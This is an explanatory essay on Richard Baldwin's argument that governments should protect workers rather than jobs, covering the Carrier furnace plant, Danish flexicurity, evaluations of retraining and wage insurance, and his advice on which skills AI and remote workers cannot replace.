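# Richard Baldwin on protecting workers instead of jobs, and on the value of human skills

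## How Baldwin came to "protect workers, not jobs", 2006 to 2016

Richard Baldwin is a trade economist at IMD Business School in Lausanne, Switzerland. Before that he taught at the Graduate Institute in Geneva and was president of the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists. He also worked on trade negotiations for President George H. W. Bush, according to CNNMoney's *Be 'very afraid' about globalization's next phase* (2016). General readers mostly know him for *The Great Convergence* (2016), *The Globotics Upheaval* (2019) and two pieces of advice. He argues that governments should help workers through technological change instead of preserving their current jobs, and that people should build skills that neither software nor remote foreign workers can supply. Both pieces of advice come from his research on trade, and the first appeared in a 2006 paper.

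A task is one of the separate pieces of work that make up a job. A bookkeeper's tasks, for example, might be entering invoices, chasing late payers and explaining the accounts to the boss. Offshoring means moving work to a lower-wage country. Baldwin later added three terms of his own, which he explained in *Globots and telemigrants* (Nelson, 2019), an interview for the news site Quartz. A white-collar robot is software that does office tasks that once needed a person. A telemigrant lives in one country and works remotely for an employer in another. Globotics, from globalisation and robotics, is his word for automation and foreign competition reaching service jobs together, through the same digital technology.

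### The 2006 argument

Baldwin wrote *Globalisation* (2006) for Finland's Economic Council, which wanted to contribute to the European debate on competitiveness during Finland's EU presidency. For most of history, he writes, people made things close to where they consumed them because moving goods was expensive. Steamships and railways let factories sit far from their customers, which Baldwin calls the first unbundling. The stages of production stayed together in one factory because they were easiest to coordinate there. Cheaper communication then let firms put different stages in different countries, which he calls the second unbundling. Japanese car and electronics makers were doing this across East Asia from about 1985. Offices followed, with American call centres moving to India as the classic example.

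Under the older arrangement, each factory competed as a whole. British cloth competed with Portuguese cloth, and a worker who was only average at one task could benefit from colleagues who were very good at theirs. Once a firm can move individual tasks, it can compare wages and productivity for each one. If German workers cost five times as much as Indian workers at some task but produce only twice as much, the German workers' jobs are at risk, even if their employer is doing well.

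Distance had protected many of them. Baldwin gives the example of a taxi driver in Stockholm, who earns far more than one in Delhi without being proportionately better at driving. The gap persists because nobody in Delhi can drive a passenger across Stockholm. A computer security analyst in Germany used to have the same protection. Then companies found that they could move routine security work to an IT office elsewhere in the same building, then to one elsewhere in Germany, and then to one in Bangalore. The analyst lost that protection despite having much more education than the driver.

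So education and sector become poor guides to who will lose. Baldwin adds that economists don't really understand the "glue" that held tasks together in one office, and so can't say when it will give way. In his small model of the problem, every worker in an office must talk once a day with every other, which is free face to face but costs money at a distance. If one person in an office of ten moves abroad, nine pairs must talk long-distance. Moving a second person adds seven such pairs, and a third adds five. After half the office has moved, each further move reduces the number of long-distance pairs, which returns to zero when all ten are abroad. While calls are expensive, the first move loses money, so the firm moves nobody. Once calls are cheap enough for the first move to save money, the later moves usually will too, unless their wage savings are much smaller. Years of no offshoring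 can therefore end with the whole office leaving, so a low level of service offshoring today is weak evidence about future levels.

An invented firm shows how this affects public aid. Say a company in Tampere makes sauna stoves and employs 200 people, 20 of them bookkeepers. Orders are good. Software and video calls improve until a contractor in India can keep the books for a third of the price, so the company moves the work there and the 20 bookkeepers lose their jobs. With lower costs, the company sells more stoves and hires ten fitters. The bookkeepers get no help from a fund for declining industries or a rescue scheme for failing firms, because neither the stove industry nor the company is in trouble. A hospital, a bank and a paper mill nearby have let their own bookkeepers go for the same reason, but official statistics show no pattern because they count by sector. A subsidy for stove-makers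 would support the fitters, whose jobs were never in danger.

Stopping firms from moving tasks abroad would not obviously help workers. Baldwin draws on the economists Gene Grossman and Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, who pointed out that workers who keep the tasks they do relatively best become more productive on average, which tends to raise their wages. Lost demand for labour pushes wages down, and falling prices for what the workers make can do the same, so the result for any group is uncertain. But a firm that is not allowed to move its weakest tasks may end up losing all its tasks. Baldwin's example is the German car industry, which might keep jobs in Germany by sending some labour-intensive ones to Poland.

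In 2006 much of this was still a forecast. American imports of computing and business services were only 0.4 percent of GDP in 2003, and a study of Britain that Baldwin cites found no sign of job losses from offshoring between 1995 and 2001. Some of his evidence fits the older rule that the low-skilled lose. In American IT industries, low-wage occupations such as telephone operators lost almost a third of their jobs between 1999 and 2004, while high-skilled problem-solving jobs grew by about 17 percent. His view that nobody can predict the changes with any accuracy is also in some tension with his four-part test for jobs that could move: they rely heavily on IT, their output can be sent over a wire, someone could write their procedures down, and they involve little face-to-face contact. His argument probably supports, at most, the claim that the changes are hard to predict from a worker's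 sector or education.

### What he told governments to do

Baldwin kept the standard advice of trade economists, that governments should ease adjustment through labour-market and training policy and maintain a safety net so that voters believe they will share in the gains. But he thought European leaders were too confident that they knew which industries were rising. They were steering people towards the "Information Society", the EU's name for an economy of analysts, programmers and others who work with information.

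He thought this might be a mistake. Many analytic jobs in Europe paid well, but their pay was set in local labour markets that foreign workers had not yet entered. Many of these jobs also passed the four-part test, so the EU could be spending money to train people for work that would stop being good once that competition arrived. Baldwin added the economist Paul Krugman's argument that things get cheaper as they become plentiful. China and India together had about 2.5 billion people, and if 10 to 20 percent of them learned to handle information online, there would be 250 to 500 million new competitors. American farming had become so efficient that the country needed very few farmers, and the same could happen to routine information work.

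Workers could lose their jobs even in a sector correctly predicted to grow. Medicine was surely a rising industry in Europe, Baldwin wrote, but if surgeons could perform keyhole operations from another country, patients everywhere would want the best surgeon, and the worst surgeons, with the same degrees, would have to find other work. Billing clerks might lose their jobs to a lower-wage country while unskilled care staff in the same hospital kept theirs.

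Baldwin therefore recommends that governments move some of the money that goes to firms and sectors into general retraining that is open to anyone. They should not draw up lists of eligible tasks, because they cannot know which tasks will be affected next. A scheme for bookkeepers in Tampere, for example, would not help draughtsmen who lost their jobs later. Schools should care more about teaching children how to learn than about any particular set of skills. Since offshoring would reach service workers suddenly and make them a new and angry lobby, governments should refuse to stop it but commit to addressing those workers' legitimate concerns.

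The slogan comes in the concluding remarks, where Baldwin calls for welfare states that "protect workers rather than jobs". He was contrasting this with employment protection legislation, which makes dismissal slow or costly. A firm that can't change its workforce at home has an extra reason to hire abroad, so such laws could send even more jobs overseas. He was not recommending an American labour market, though. Northern European governments collected around half of national output, which gave them plenty of room to separate a worker's cost to the firm from the worker's take-home pay. Only the cost to the firm has to change for the economy to adjust.

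Baldwin gave retraining more attention in *Misthinking globalisation*, a 2013 keynote speech. He expected fewer people to spend a lifetime in one job or even one sector, so he thought governments should get children used to lifelong learning and give adults the institutions and incentives to keep retraining. He now cited Denmark as a country that protected workers and Spain as one that protected jobs. But if nobody can predict which tasks will last, retraining for any particular one is a gamble. Baldwin's partial answer is that people should expect to retrain more than once.

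### The Carrier factory

In December 2016, Baldwin was in the news for *The Great Convergence*, whose manuscript he told ProMarket he had finished that March. The book deals with a future wave of globalisation, in which remote workers and remotely operated robots would bring foreign competition to services. But Donald Trump had just won the American presidency, and one of Nelson's questions to Baldwin in *Brace yourself* (2016) was about a furnace factory, a real case to which the slogan could be applied.

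Carrier, a maker of heating and cooling equipment, announced in February 2016 that it would close its Indianapolis furnace factory and move production to Monterrey, Mexico. It planned to cut about 1,400 production jobs and save $65 million a year, according to the Daily Herald's *Carrier deal touted by Trump unusual for Indiana*. Trump campaigned on the case, and after he won, the company partly reversed its decision. Indiana offered incentives worth up to $7 million. The Indianapolis Business Journal reported that Carrier had to keep 1,069 jobs in the city for 12 years to collect the largest part. Of these, 269 were research and headquarters jobs that it had never planned to move, so the deal saved about 800. About 600 production jobs still went to Mexico.

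Baldwin called efforts to save jobs like those at Carrier a fool's errand. In an exchange preserved in Afflictor's *We Shouldn’t Try And Protect Jobs; We Should Protect Workers*, he predicted that the saved jobs would go anyway "after a year or two", either to robots or to Mexico or China. The work was routine, which made it the easiest to automate. And if staying in America made Carrier inefficient, its customers would turn to competitors in Japan or Germany, and the jobs would still disappear.

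There was already evidence for Baldwin's view. As part of the deal, Carrier had promised to invest $16 million in the plant, but the money was for automation, which its chief executive said would ultimately mean fewer jobs there (Associated Press, 2017). The deal was also not the first attempt to keep the jobs with public money. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Carrier to invest $36.5M in local plant, create 276 jobs* describes an earlier request for a city tax break, under which the company would keep 1,450 jobs and add 276 by the end of 2015. Carrier announced the closure weeks after that date.

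Still, his timetable was wrong. Carrier laid off about 340 people in July 2017 and another 215 in January 2018, according to CBS News' *More layoffs at Carrier factory Trump touted last year*, but the deal had never covered those jobs. In November 2019 it was rehiring more than 120 former workers, perhaps only for the busy season, according to Indiana Public Media's *Carrier Plant Rehires 120+ Former Workers For Unknown Time* (2019). PolitiFact's *Fewer jobs, but plant remains open* reports that in June 2020 the union put the number of jobs at the plant at roughly 700. The Encyclopedia of Indianapolis' *Carrier Corporation* reports 800 saved positions in October 2020, with people working seven days a week, and says the company was still in compliance at the end of the year.

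The factory was running in July 2026, when Carrier advertised for a supervisor to look after its presses, conveyors and robotic cells (Carrier's *Industrial Maintenance Supervisor* (2026)). The advertisement doesn't show how many of the 800 jobs remain. If the 12-year condition began in 2017, it lasts until 2029, and no one will know until after that whether the plant can survive without it.

Baldwin instead wanted the northern European approach, in which unions, companies and government work together to provide comprehensive retraining and help with housing and relocation. He told Nelson that it doesn't always work, but that most people there feel the government is helping them. The Indianapolis workers got more limited help from their employer. Their severance agreement gave them one week's pay for each year of service, six months of medical insurance and reimbursement for training, according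 to the Associated Press (2016).

Duane Oreskovic, whom Carrier laid off after about five years, would have received roughly five weeks' pay on those terms. He took classes and earned a certificate in apartment maintenance. Four years after the deal, he told WFYI that he was doing temporary work for much less money (*Four Years Later, Trump-Carrier Deal Doesn't Slow Offshoring As Some Had Hoped* (2020)). In October 2026 Carrier announced a factory in Fort Worth, Texas, with 1,500 planned jobs making cooling equipment for data centres (WBAP's *Carrier’s $600M Fort Worth Plant Brings 1,500 Planned Jobs* (2026)). Relocation help is meant for openings like these, but the announcement came nine years after the first layoffs.

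### The case for saving a plant

Baldwin's slogan doesn't cover people who never worked at the factory. Oreskovic showed the WFYI reporter a row of shops across from the plant, where Carrier workers used to buy lunch. The barbershop was gone, and the bar had been through three owners in four years. The plant had lost fewer than half its jobs by then. Retraining a furnace worker does nothing for the barber, and helping that worker move to another city leaves the barber worse off. Chuck Jones, who had led the union local, said in Marketplace's *Has Trump kept his promises to U.S. manufacturing and Carrier?* (2020) that after factory closures in the area he had seen people lose their car, then their house, then their marriage, and that some had taken their own lives. Baldwin had conceded part of this in his 2013 speech, noting that a good local job supports other local jobs in a way that a job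 abroad does not.

These accounts are anecdotal, and by late 2020 a bar could have failed for reasons unrelated to Carrier. But the deal cost little. The state paid $7 million for 800 jobs, or $8,750 each. The jobs under the agreement paid an average of $30.91 an hour, according to Fortune (2016), so the state spent about seven weeks' wages per job and has had most of a decade of employment in return. Even if all of those jobs eventually go, some workers will have reached retirement by then and others will have had years to prepare.

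It is much less clear that a government could do this routinely. Carrier gave up a large part of a $65 million annual saving for about $700,000 a year, which suggests that a call from the president-elect mattered more than the tax credits. Nobody made such a call for the sister plant in Huntington, also in Indiana, in a county where manufacturing provided about a fifth of all jobs (Fortune (2016)). The company moved 700 jobs out of that factory. The rescue was aimed at one building and missed these jobs, much as one would expect from Baldwin's 2006 argument.

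Baldwin has a harder time dismissing the value of delay. In the 2013 speech he said that governments used to cut tariffs gradually, which gave people time to move out of declining industries, but that they had no such control over communication technology. The Carrier deal gave 800 people some of that time. In his 2019 book, which Nelson quotes, Baldwin suggested that the backlash might grow into a movement called "shelterism", which would seek a little shelter from progress without opposing it.

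## What Baldwin asks of governments, and how well adjustment support works

In his 2019 book *The Globotics Upheaval*, Baldwin added that digital technology displaces workers at an explosive pace, while the economy replaces their jobs at the ordinary historical pace. He told Nelson that this gap exists because AI companies hope to get rich by displacing workers, and nobody has a comparable plan for creating jobs. In RNZ's *Richard Baldwin* (2019), a New Zealand radio interview, he said that losing 100 million jobs over 20 years would be no problem, but that 100 million people having to change jobs within five or ten years would be a big one.

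The pace of job losses matters because replacement jobs take time to create. As a rough illustration, suppose an economy can create five million replacement jobs a year. If it loses 100 million jobs over 20 years, it loses five million a year and nobody waits long for a new one. If it loses them over ten years, 50 million people are out of work by the end of that period, and it takes another ten years for them all to find jobs. If it loses them over five years, 75 million are out of work and it takes another 15 years. In all three cases everyone has a job after 20 years, which is roughly how Baldwin can call himself a pessimist in the short run and an optimist in the long run.

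Baldwin expects these workers to drop into worse jobs rather than stay out of work. He predicted this "down grade unemployment" in his slides for a Tokyo conference, *AI, Globalisation and the Future of Work* (2022), and gave Nelson the example of paralegals becoming Uber drivers. The unemployment rate could therefore look healthy while this happens.

Baldwin's evidence for the speed was mostly about computers. He told RNZ that a 2015 iPhone was 120 million times faster than the mainframe behind the Apollo 11 mission, and that the 2017 model was two and a half times faster again. Speed thus grew by the equivalent of 120 million Apollo mainframes in 46 years, and by another 180 million in the next two. But processing power is a poor guide to dismissals, because a firm still has to reorganise its work before it can do without anyone. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) cites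 a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from the summer of 2026, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 percent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3 percent figure is rough, since it represents fewer than 40 people, but it is far too low to indicate an upheaval.

### Plan A, Plan B and the "nuclear option"

In May 2021 Baldwin spoke to SEV, a Greek business federation in Athens. His slides, *The Globotics Upheaval* (2021), give governments three options. Plan A is adjustment support, meaning income support, retraining, and help with job search and relocation for people who must change work. He describes it as "Nothing new, just more of it & faster". Plan B is shelterism, meaning rules that slow the displacement of service workers. Plan D (there is no Plan C) is what he calls the "nuclear option", using employment protection legislation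 to slow the adoption of both AI and remote intelligence, his label for the work telemigrants supply.

The nuclear option could work because software that does a clerk's tasks saves little until the firm stops paying the clerk. If dismissal costs a year's salary, the firm may wait. Baldwin concedes that this would slow things down, but he warns of severe unintended consequences. He described one in 2006, when he argued that strict dismissal laws push firms to hire abroad. Such laws can also protect people who already have jobs at the expense of those looking for one, because a firm that expects trouble dismissing people has a reason to leave its next vacancy empty.

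Readers of the 2019 book disagree about Plan B. Larsen's review for Reuters Breakingviews, *The hollowing out of white-collar work*, interprets Baldwin as recommending shelterism, in which governments use existing rules to slow progress and give industries time to adapt, because better skills are no longer enough. *Machine learned*, in strategy+business, says Baldwin ends the book by calling for a Danish-style safety net. Lu (2019), a University of Delaware professor, describes Baldwin's policy goal in a summary titled *The Globotics Upheaval* as protecting workers instead of jobs, so that a majority of voters will accept rapid displacement.

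Baldwin's own words mostly support the second reading, that shelterism is mainly a forecast. The book's abstract predicts that shelterism will counter the upheaval in the short run. In *Almost everyone's job will be changed by this*, a 2019 interview with getAbstract, he expected many more workers to try to slow the process with regulations, as they had with Uber. Even the Athens slide on Plan B is about what workers "will want". However, he did put shelterism on a list of things governments can do, and RNZ paraphrases him as saying that governments may need to regulate the pace of change. He seems to regard shelterism as tolerable, but he clearly prefers Plan A.

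Baldwin's account has done fairly well as a forecast. In August 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work such as scheduling. This is close to the kind of rule Baldwin described, which shelters a professional service but allows the technology in the back office. Legislators also had a separate reason for the ban. Bad advice from a chatbot can hurt a patient, so the ban would make sense even if no therapist's job were at risk.

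The dockworkers' case fits Baldwin's prediction less closely. In February 2025 the union for ports on the American East and Gulf coasts ratified a six-year contract that raises pay by 62 percent, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment, and allows partial automation subject to terms on staffing. Baldwin had office workers in mind, and the dockworkers won their shelter by striking against their employers, without any new law. But it is the kind of temporary shelter he predicted, and it expires in 2030.

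### Flexicurity for one bookkeeper

Baldwin's model for Plan A is Denmark. He told The World, an American radio programme, in 2019 that Danish firms hire and fire freely, and that the government then does whatever is necessary to get displaced workers new jobs. He thinks this combination, usually called flexicurity, is one reason why Danes accept globalisation and automation.

A hypothetical bookkeeper in Odense earns 36,000 kroner a month, about €4,800, and has worked for the same firm for four years. The firm dismisses her after buying software that does most of her tasks. Danish law gives salaried staff with her length of service four months' notice, so "freely" slightly overstates how easily the firm can dismiss her.

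Ilsøe and Larsen (2023), in *Flexicurity and the future of work*, describe what she can claim next. She needs to have belonged to an unemployment insurance fund for a year, as about four in five Danish workers do, and to have worked 1,924 hours in the past three years, which equals one year of full-time work at 37 hours a week. She can then draw benefit for up to two years. The benefit replaces 90 percent of earlier pay, but a cap, set at 19,351 kroner a month in 2022, limits her to about 54 percent. The job centre helps her search and may send her on a course, perhaps in payroll or auditing. If all goes well, another employer hires her, knowing that it can let her go again if business declines.

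The cap matters more than the 90 percent rate, because anyone who earned over about 21,500 kroner a month hits it. A lawyer who earned 60,000 would get 32 percent of her earlier pay, unless she had bought extra cover. Relative to pay, flexicurity is therefore least generous to the professionals Baldwin expects globotics to affect. Ilsøe and Larsen report that the average replacement rate has dropped five percentage points in 20 years, because the cap has not kept up with prices or wages.

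Denmark spends about 1.2 percent of GDP on retraining and job-search programmes, compared with 0.3 percent in Britain, where firing workers is about as easy. A British worker's contributory benefit was at most £84.80 a week and stopped after six months. Yet the employment rate is 77 percent in Denmark and 76 percent in Britain, and a slightly larger share of British workers change jobs each year. Ilsøe and Larsen conclude that Danish security doesn't reduce mobility, which seems right. The comparison offers no evidence that the extra spending gets more people into work, but it does show that Danes have far more to live on while they look for a job.

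### What the evaluations found

Countries differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show whether a programme works. Several economists have instead compared similar workers who did and did not get help.

The closest American equivalent to Plan A was Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Officials first had to certify that a group of workers had lost their jobs because of imports or offshoring. Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) evaluated the programme for the US Department of Labor by matching participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment insurance and following both groups for four years. Participants earned less than the comparison group while they were in training, as one would expect, but they were still earning less in the fourth year. The evaluators put the net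 cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

That is a bad result, though matching has a known weakness. Workers who sign up for two years of retraining may already know that their prospects are poor, and a matched comparison would count their low earnings as an effect of the programme. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by using differences between the officials who decided cases. Some were more lenient than others, and which official a group of workers got was close to random. Hyman compared workers whom a lenient official had approved with similar workers whom a strict one had turned down. In a sample of 300,000 workers, approval raised a worker's total earnings over ten years by about $50,000, but the yearly gain shrank over time and had disappeared by the tenth year.

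*What Works for the Unemployed?* (Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen, 2023), a Danish study with a similar design, found more encouraging results for training itself. The study relied on job centres assigning people to caseworkers more or less at random, and on some caseworkers sending more people to classes than others. Classroom training raised employment by about 25 percent two years after the job loss, partly by helping people change occupation. Simply comparing trained and untrained people had made the same courses look much less effective.

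Wage insurance instead supplements the pay of displaced workers who take lower-paid jobs. Under the trade programme, those aged 50 or over could get half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared people who were just old enough to qualify with people who were just too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the scheme paid for itself. It works by making a worse job easier to accept. If Baldwin is right about downgrading, wage insurance would replace some of the lost pay but would not prevent workers from moving into worse jobs.

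The early verdict on American retraining was probably too harsh, and well-run support seems to help. It is less certain how far this applies to AI. The people in these studies moved into an economy with plenty of other work, and the fading gains in Hyman's study suggest that one round of training may not last a career. The trade programme also would not have helped someone who lost a job to software, because the law required trade to be the cause. Baldwin warned in 2006 against limiting eligibility for support in this way. Congress let the programme's authorisation lapse in July 2022, and the Labor Department then stopped certifying new groups of workers.

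### People who were never hired

All of this support begins when someone loses a job, but Baldwin told getAbstract in 2019 that displacement might first appear as "a cessation of new hires rather than firings". His example came from an immigration officer he had met on arriving in New Zealand. No officer had lost a job to automated passport booths, because visitor numbers were rising, but the service had stopped training new officers.

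American data now look rather like this. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit, estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic growth would imply (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). Two dozen large companies and philanthropies back RAISE US, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to people whom firms never hired. They name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

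The 1.5 million is the gap between the actual number of jobs, about 31.9 million, and the number there would be if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. Nobody can identify the people who would have held the missing jobs, and some of them are presumably working in those 4.4 million other jobs.

At Davos in January 2026, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson described payroll records covering some 900 occupations (Digital Watch, *Preventing Jobless Growth*, 2026). Employment of people aged 22 to 26 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 percent, and by about 16 percent in newer data. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The head of the IT services company Cognizant, on the same panel, was surprised because his company had just hired more graduates than ever. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports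 that among new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and initial earnings by 13 percent. Part of the drop in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors, which is the downgrading Baldwin describes, occurring at the start of a career.

A graduate who applies for 80 junior accounting posts that firms have decided not to fill would get no notice or severance, because nobody has dismissed her. She would have too little recent work to claim American unemployment insurance, and wage insurance couldn't top up her pay because she has no old wage to compare it with. She would get more help in Denmark. The 1,924-hour rule would normally exclude her, but recent graduates who join a fund promptly can claim a lower benefit for a shorter time, and the job centre would help her either way.

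Baldwin's 2006 proposal for general retraining would cover her too, because it is open to anyone and so avoids the weakness of support that depends on a dismissal. But a course can't replace the vacancy. In an essay that Irwin and Brown quote, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, argues that governments should aim first at full employment. He would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This goes well beyond Plan A, which assumes that the new jobs will come and that people need help reaching them.

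### Whether retraining can keep up

Bhaskar Chakravorti, who studies the digital economy at Tufts University, thinks traditional retraining can't match the speed of AI. According to a summary by his research group, Digital Planet (2026), he argues that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk within five years, many of them senior white-collar ones, and that the number rises to 19.5 million if adoption is faster. He wants people to get training before AI reaches their work, and an "AI dividend" to share the gains.

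Training people earlier would give them more time, but as Baldwin argued in 2006, nobody knows which tasks will go. Training after a dismissal comes late, but by then the worker knows which job has gone and which employers are hiring.

The consultancy McKinsey offers a less alarming forecast. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range: six to 16 million) may need to leave declining occupations over the next decade, and that the economy could create more jobs than automation replaces. Only about one in seven of those workers could change occupations with little or no retraining. One obstacle is that roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

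This puts Plan B in conflict with Plan A. Larsen notes that licences and local qualifications already protect some European professions from foreign competition, and that these professions are well placed to put up barriers against telemigrants. The same licences can also keep out a displaced bookkeeper from the next town. As more professions gain this protection, displaced workers who receive adjustment support have fewer occupations to move into.

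Many economists now share Baldwin's worry about speed. On 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson and three colleagues published a short statement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), with more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. It warns that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and possibly displace many workers. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to each of steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. By 15 July nearly 2,000 people had signed, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

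*Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn* (Ethier, 2026) does not include Baldwin among the business-school professors it listed on the first day. It named only some of the professors who signed, and the list of signatories kept growing, so it is unclear whether Baldwin signed.

The statement is also much vaguer than his plans. The signatories ask for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without specifying any, and Silicon Canals, a technology news site, points out that they leave open who would pay for retraining. They want to steer AI towards complementing people. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected that policymakers would be acting before they had any idea what they were doing, and said he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who signed, replied that AI companies are already steering AI towards displacing people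 from meaningful work. Baldwin's three plans don't try to steer AI. They differ in how fast to allow its adoption and how much to help the people it displaces.

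## Baldwin's advice to workers, 2019 to 2026

Baldwin bases his advice to workers on the same forecast as his advice to governments, that software and telemigrants will take over many office tasks. He says people should get good at whatever is left. In his Athens slides he calls this a "process of elimination", in which people will do the work that globots (white-collar robots and telemigrants) can't.

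### Working out what is left

Baldwin bases his view of what software can't do on how machine learning works. In an interview about his 2019 book on Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's radio show, he said that before 2016 programmers had to spell out what a computer should do in every situation. With machine learning, they show the computer, say, a million pictures of cats and ten million pictures of other things, and it builds a huge statistical model for guessing which is which. Computers can therefore do things that people can do but can't explain, such as telling a car from a bus.

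Machine learning needs a large dataset, a clear question and a clear outcome. Recognising cats in pictures meets all three conditions. Suppose instead that a manager wants to know why a good team has stopped trying. Nobody has a million labelled examples of demoralised teams, the manager may be asking the wrong question, and it could take a year to find out whether the answer was right. Baldwin expected people to keep doing tasks like this, and his list included motivating and managing people, creativity, ethics and dealing with unfamiliar situations.

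Telemigrants are people, so they can do everything on that list, but they can't be physically present. Baldwin therefore told getAbstract that workers should develop skills that involve operating machinery or being with other people. He also said they should focus on tasks that are hard to automate, such as those for which a big dataset is hard to gather.

A task is safe only if neither software nor a remote worker abroad can do it. Someone who motivates a sales team over video calls has a very human job, but a person in Nairobi could do it for less. A ticket clerk works face to face with customers, but a machine can sell the tickets. The human skills Baldwin lists protect people only from software, which is easy to miss when he gives the list by itself, as he did on The World.

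This is also why he thought more education was no longer enough. He told Knowledge at Wharton that the old advice to get more education had worked because automation and globalisation affected only industries like farming, mining and manufacturing. More education made people more likely to enter a profession that neither affected. Now that digital technology was affecting those professions too, people had to ask which skills to learn. He thought everyone would need basic digital fluency, and that managing people was much harder to replace than drawing architectural plans or searching legal documents for evidence, even though architects and lawyers spend years in university.

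### The test applied to a paralegal

Baldwin wants people to list their own chores and ask of each one whether software or somebody on a screen could do it. Take an invented paralegal who works 40 hours a week at a law firm in Leeds. By his 2019 criteria, the answers might look like this:

| Task | Hours a week | Could software do it? | Could a remote worker do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching documents for evidence | 12 | Yes | Yes |
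| Drafting routine letters and forms | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping track of court deadlines | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Coaxing a reluctant witness by phone | 4 | No | Yes |
| Noticing that a client's request may be improper | 2 | No | Yes |
| Sitting with upset clients to take their statements | 6 | No | No |
| Helping the barrister in the courtroom | 4 | No | No |

Software could take 24 of the 40 hours and a remote worker another six, which leaves ten. The occupation would survive, but a firm with four paralegals would have enough of this work for only one. Baldwin compares this to the tractor, which didn't eliminate farmers but let fewer of them do the work. If cheaper legal services brought in twice as many clients, the firm would need two paralegals.

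The last column is the least certain. In November 2021, Baldwin said, "If you can do your job from home, be scared," according to Thier's *Remote work could be why you lose your job* (2023). But in a book chapter on offshoring, Baldwin and Dingel distinguish between jobs that people can do from home and jobs that firms can move abroad. During the pandemic, the same workers did the same jobs from home, so only the nature of the job mattered. When a firm moves a job abroad, a different person does it, and that person may be unfamiliar with English court forms, for example.

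Baldwin's real-world example is the London Underground. He told getAbstract that when machines took over selling and checking tickets, the staff became customer representatives on the platforms, where they use their people skills to help passengers. The new work passes both tests, because a lost passenger could ask almost anything and wants to ask someone in person. Baldwin gave no figures for how many ticket staff made the move or what happened to their pay. In his account, they also stayed with the same employer, which made the change much easier than the one most displaced workers face.

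His advice is in some tension with his 2006 warning against steering people towards particular skills, because a list of what AI can't do is also a prediction about which tasks will last. A partial defence is that workers have to learn something, and one worker's wrong guess doesn't affect a whole country, as a government's might. The abilities on his list are also broad enough to be useful in many jobs. But the list depends on his account of what machine learning needs, which soon became dated. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, had learned from enormous amounts of general text, so it could attempt tasks for which nobody had gathered a dataset.

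### AI as a power drill

"AI won't take your job – it's someone using AI who will take your job," Baldwin said in May 2023, according to the World Economic Forum's *Growth Summit 2023* (2023). In Business Insider's *This phrase about AI not taking your job sounds smart* (2024), he said he wasn't sure he had coined the phrase and compared AI to a lawn mower or a power drill. In 2019 he had told people to find work that software couldn't do, and by 2023 he was also telling them to use the software.

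The phrase doesn't rule out a fall in the number of jobs. In IMD's *AI's new skills twist* (2024), Baldwin wrote that one copy editor with AI might do the work of an entire team and still have time for other skilled tasks. That editor benefits, but if the firm has no other work for the rest of the team, they lose their jobs to somebody using AI.

Baldwin was more interested in who would gain. He argued that people at the top of a profession rely on patterns learned from long experience, and that AI can copy any experience that shows up in data. A nurse with a medical AI could therefore take over some of a doctor's tasks, while the doctor would gain less from the same tool. He expected new "middle jobs" between doctors and nurses, and between lawyers and paralegals. The paralegal in Leeds might lose the document searches but pick up some of the solicitor's work. His examples of abilities that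 would be harder to turn into training data were now motivating people and managing large groups. They did not include creativity or ethics, which were both on the 2019 list.

He set out the reasoning most fully in *Unexpected consequences of GenAI for globalisation* (2024), his slides for a December talk at RIETI, a research institute in Tokyo. He argued that generative AI "does not work on its own" and compared it to Microsoft Office, which every firm uses just to keep up with the others. He also contrasted factory work with office work. A toaster factory makes a standard product, but a report on how to market toasters always leaves out some analysis that nobody had time for. Baldwin expected workers to spend the time AI saves on such unfinished work. He asked his audience whether smartphones and laptops had let them finish the day's work earlier.

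Most office workers will recognise this, but it assumes that the employer would rather have a better report than the same report for less money. Some employers would rather save the money.

He also expected AI to reduce inequality. He cited a study of 750 consultants in which ChatGPT cut the time for consulting tasks by 25 percent and raised quality by 40 percent, with the least skilled gaining most. In his illustration, AI raises the skills of high earners by 10 percent and those of low earners by 30 percent, and their incomes rise by the same amounts. It is doubtful that incomes would rise in step with skills. If every paralegal becomes 30 percent better, good paralegal work becomes plentiful and its price may fall, by the same logic that Baldwin applied to information work in 2006. In the same talk he predicted a "global tidal wave of talent" from abroad, which would push wages for such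 work down further.

### Two hundred workers in two countries

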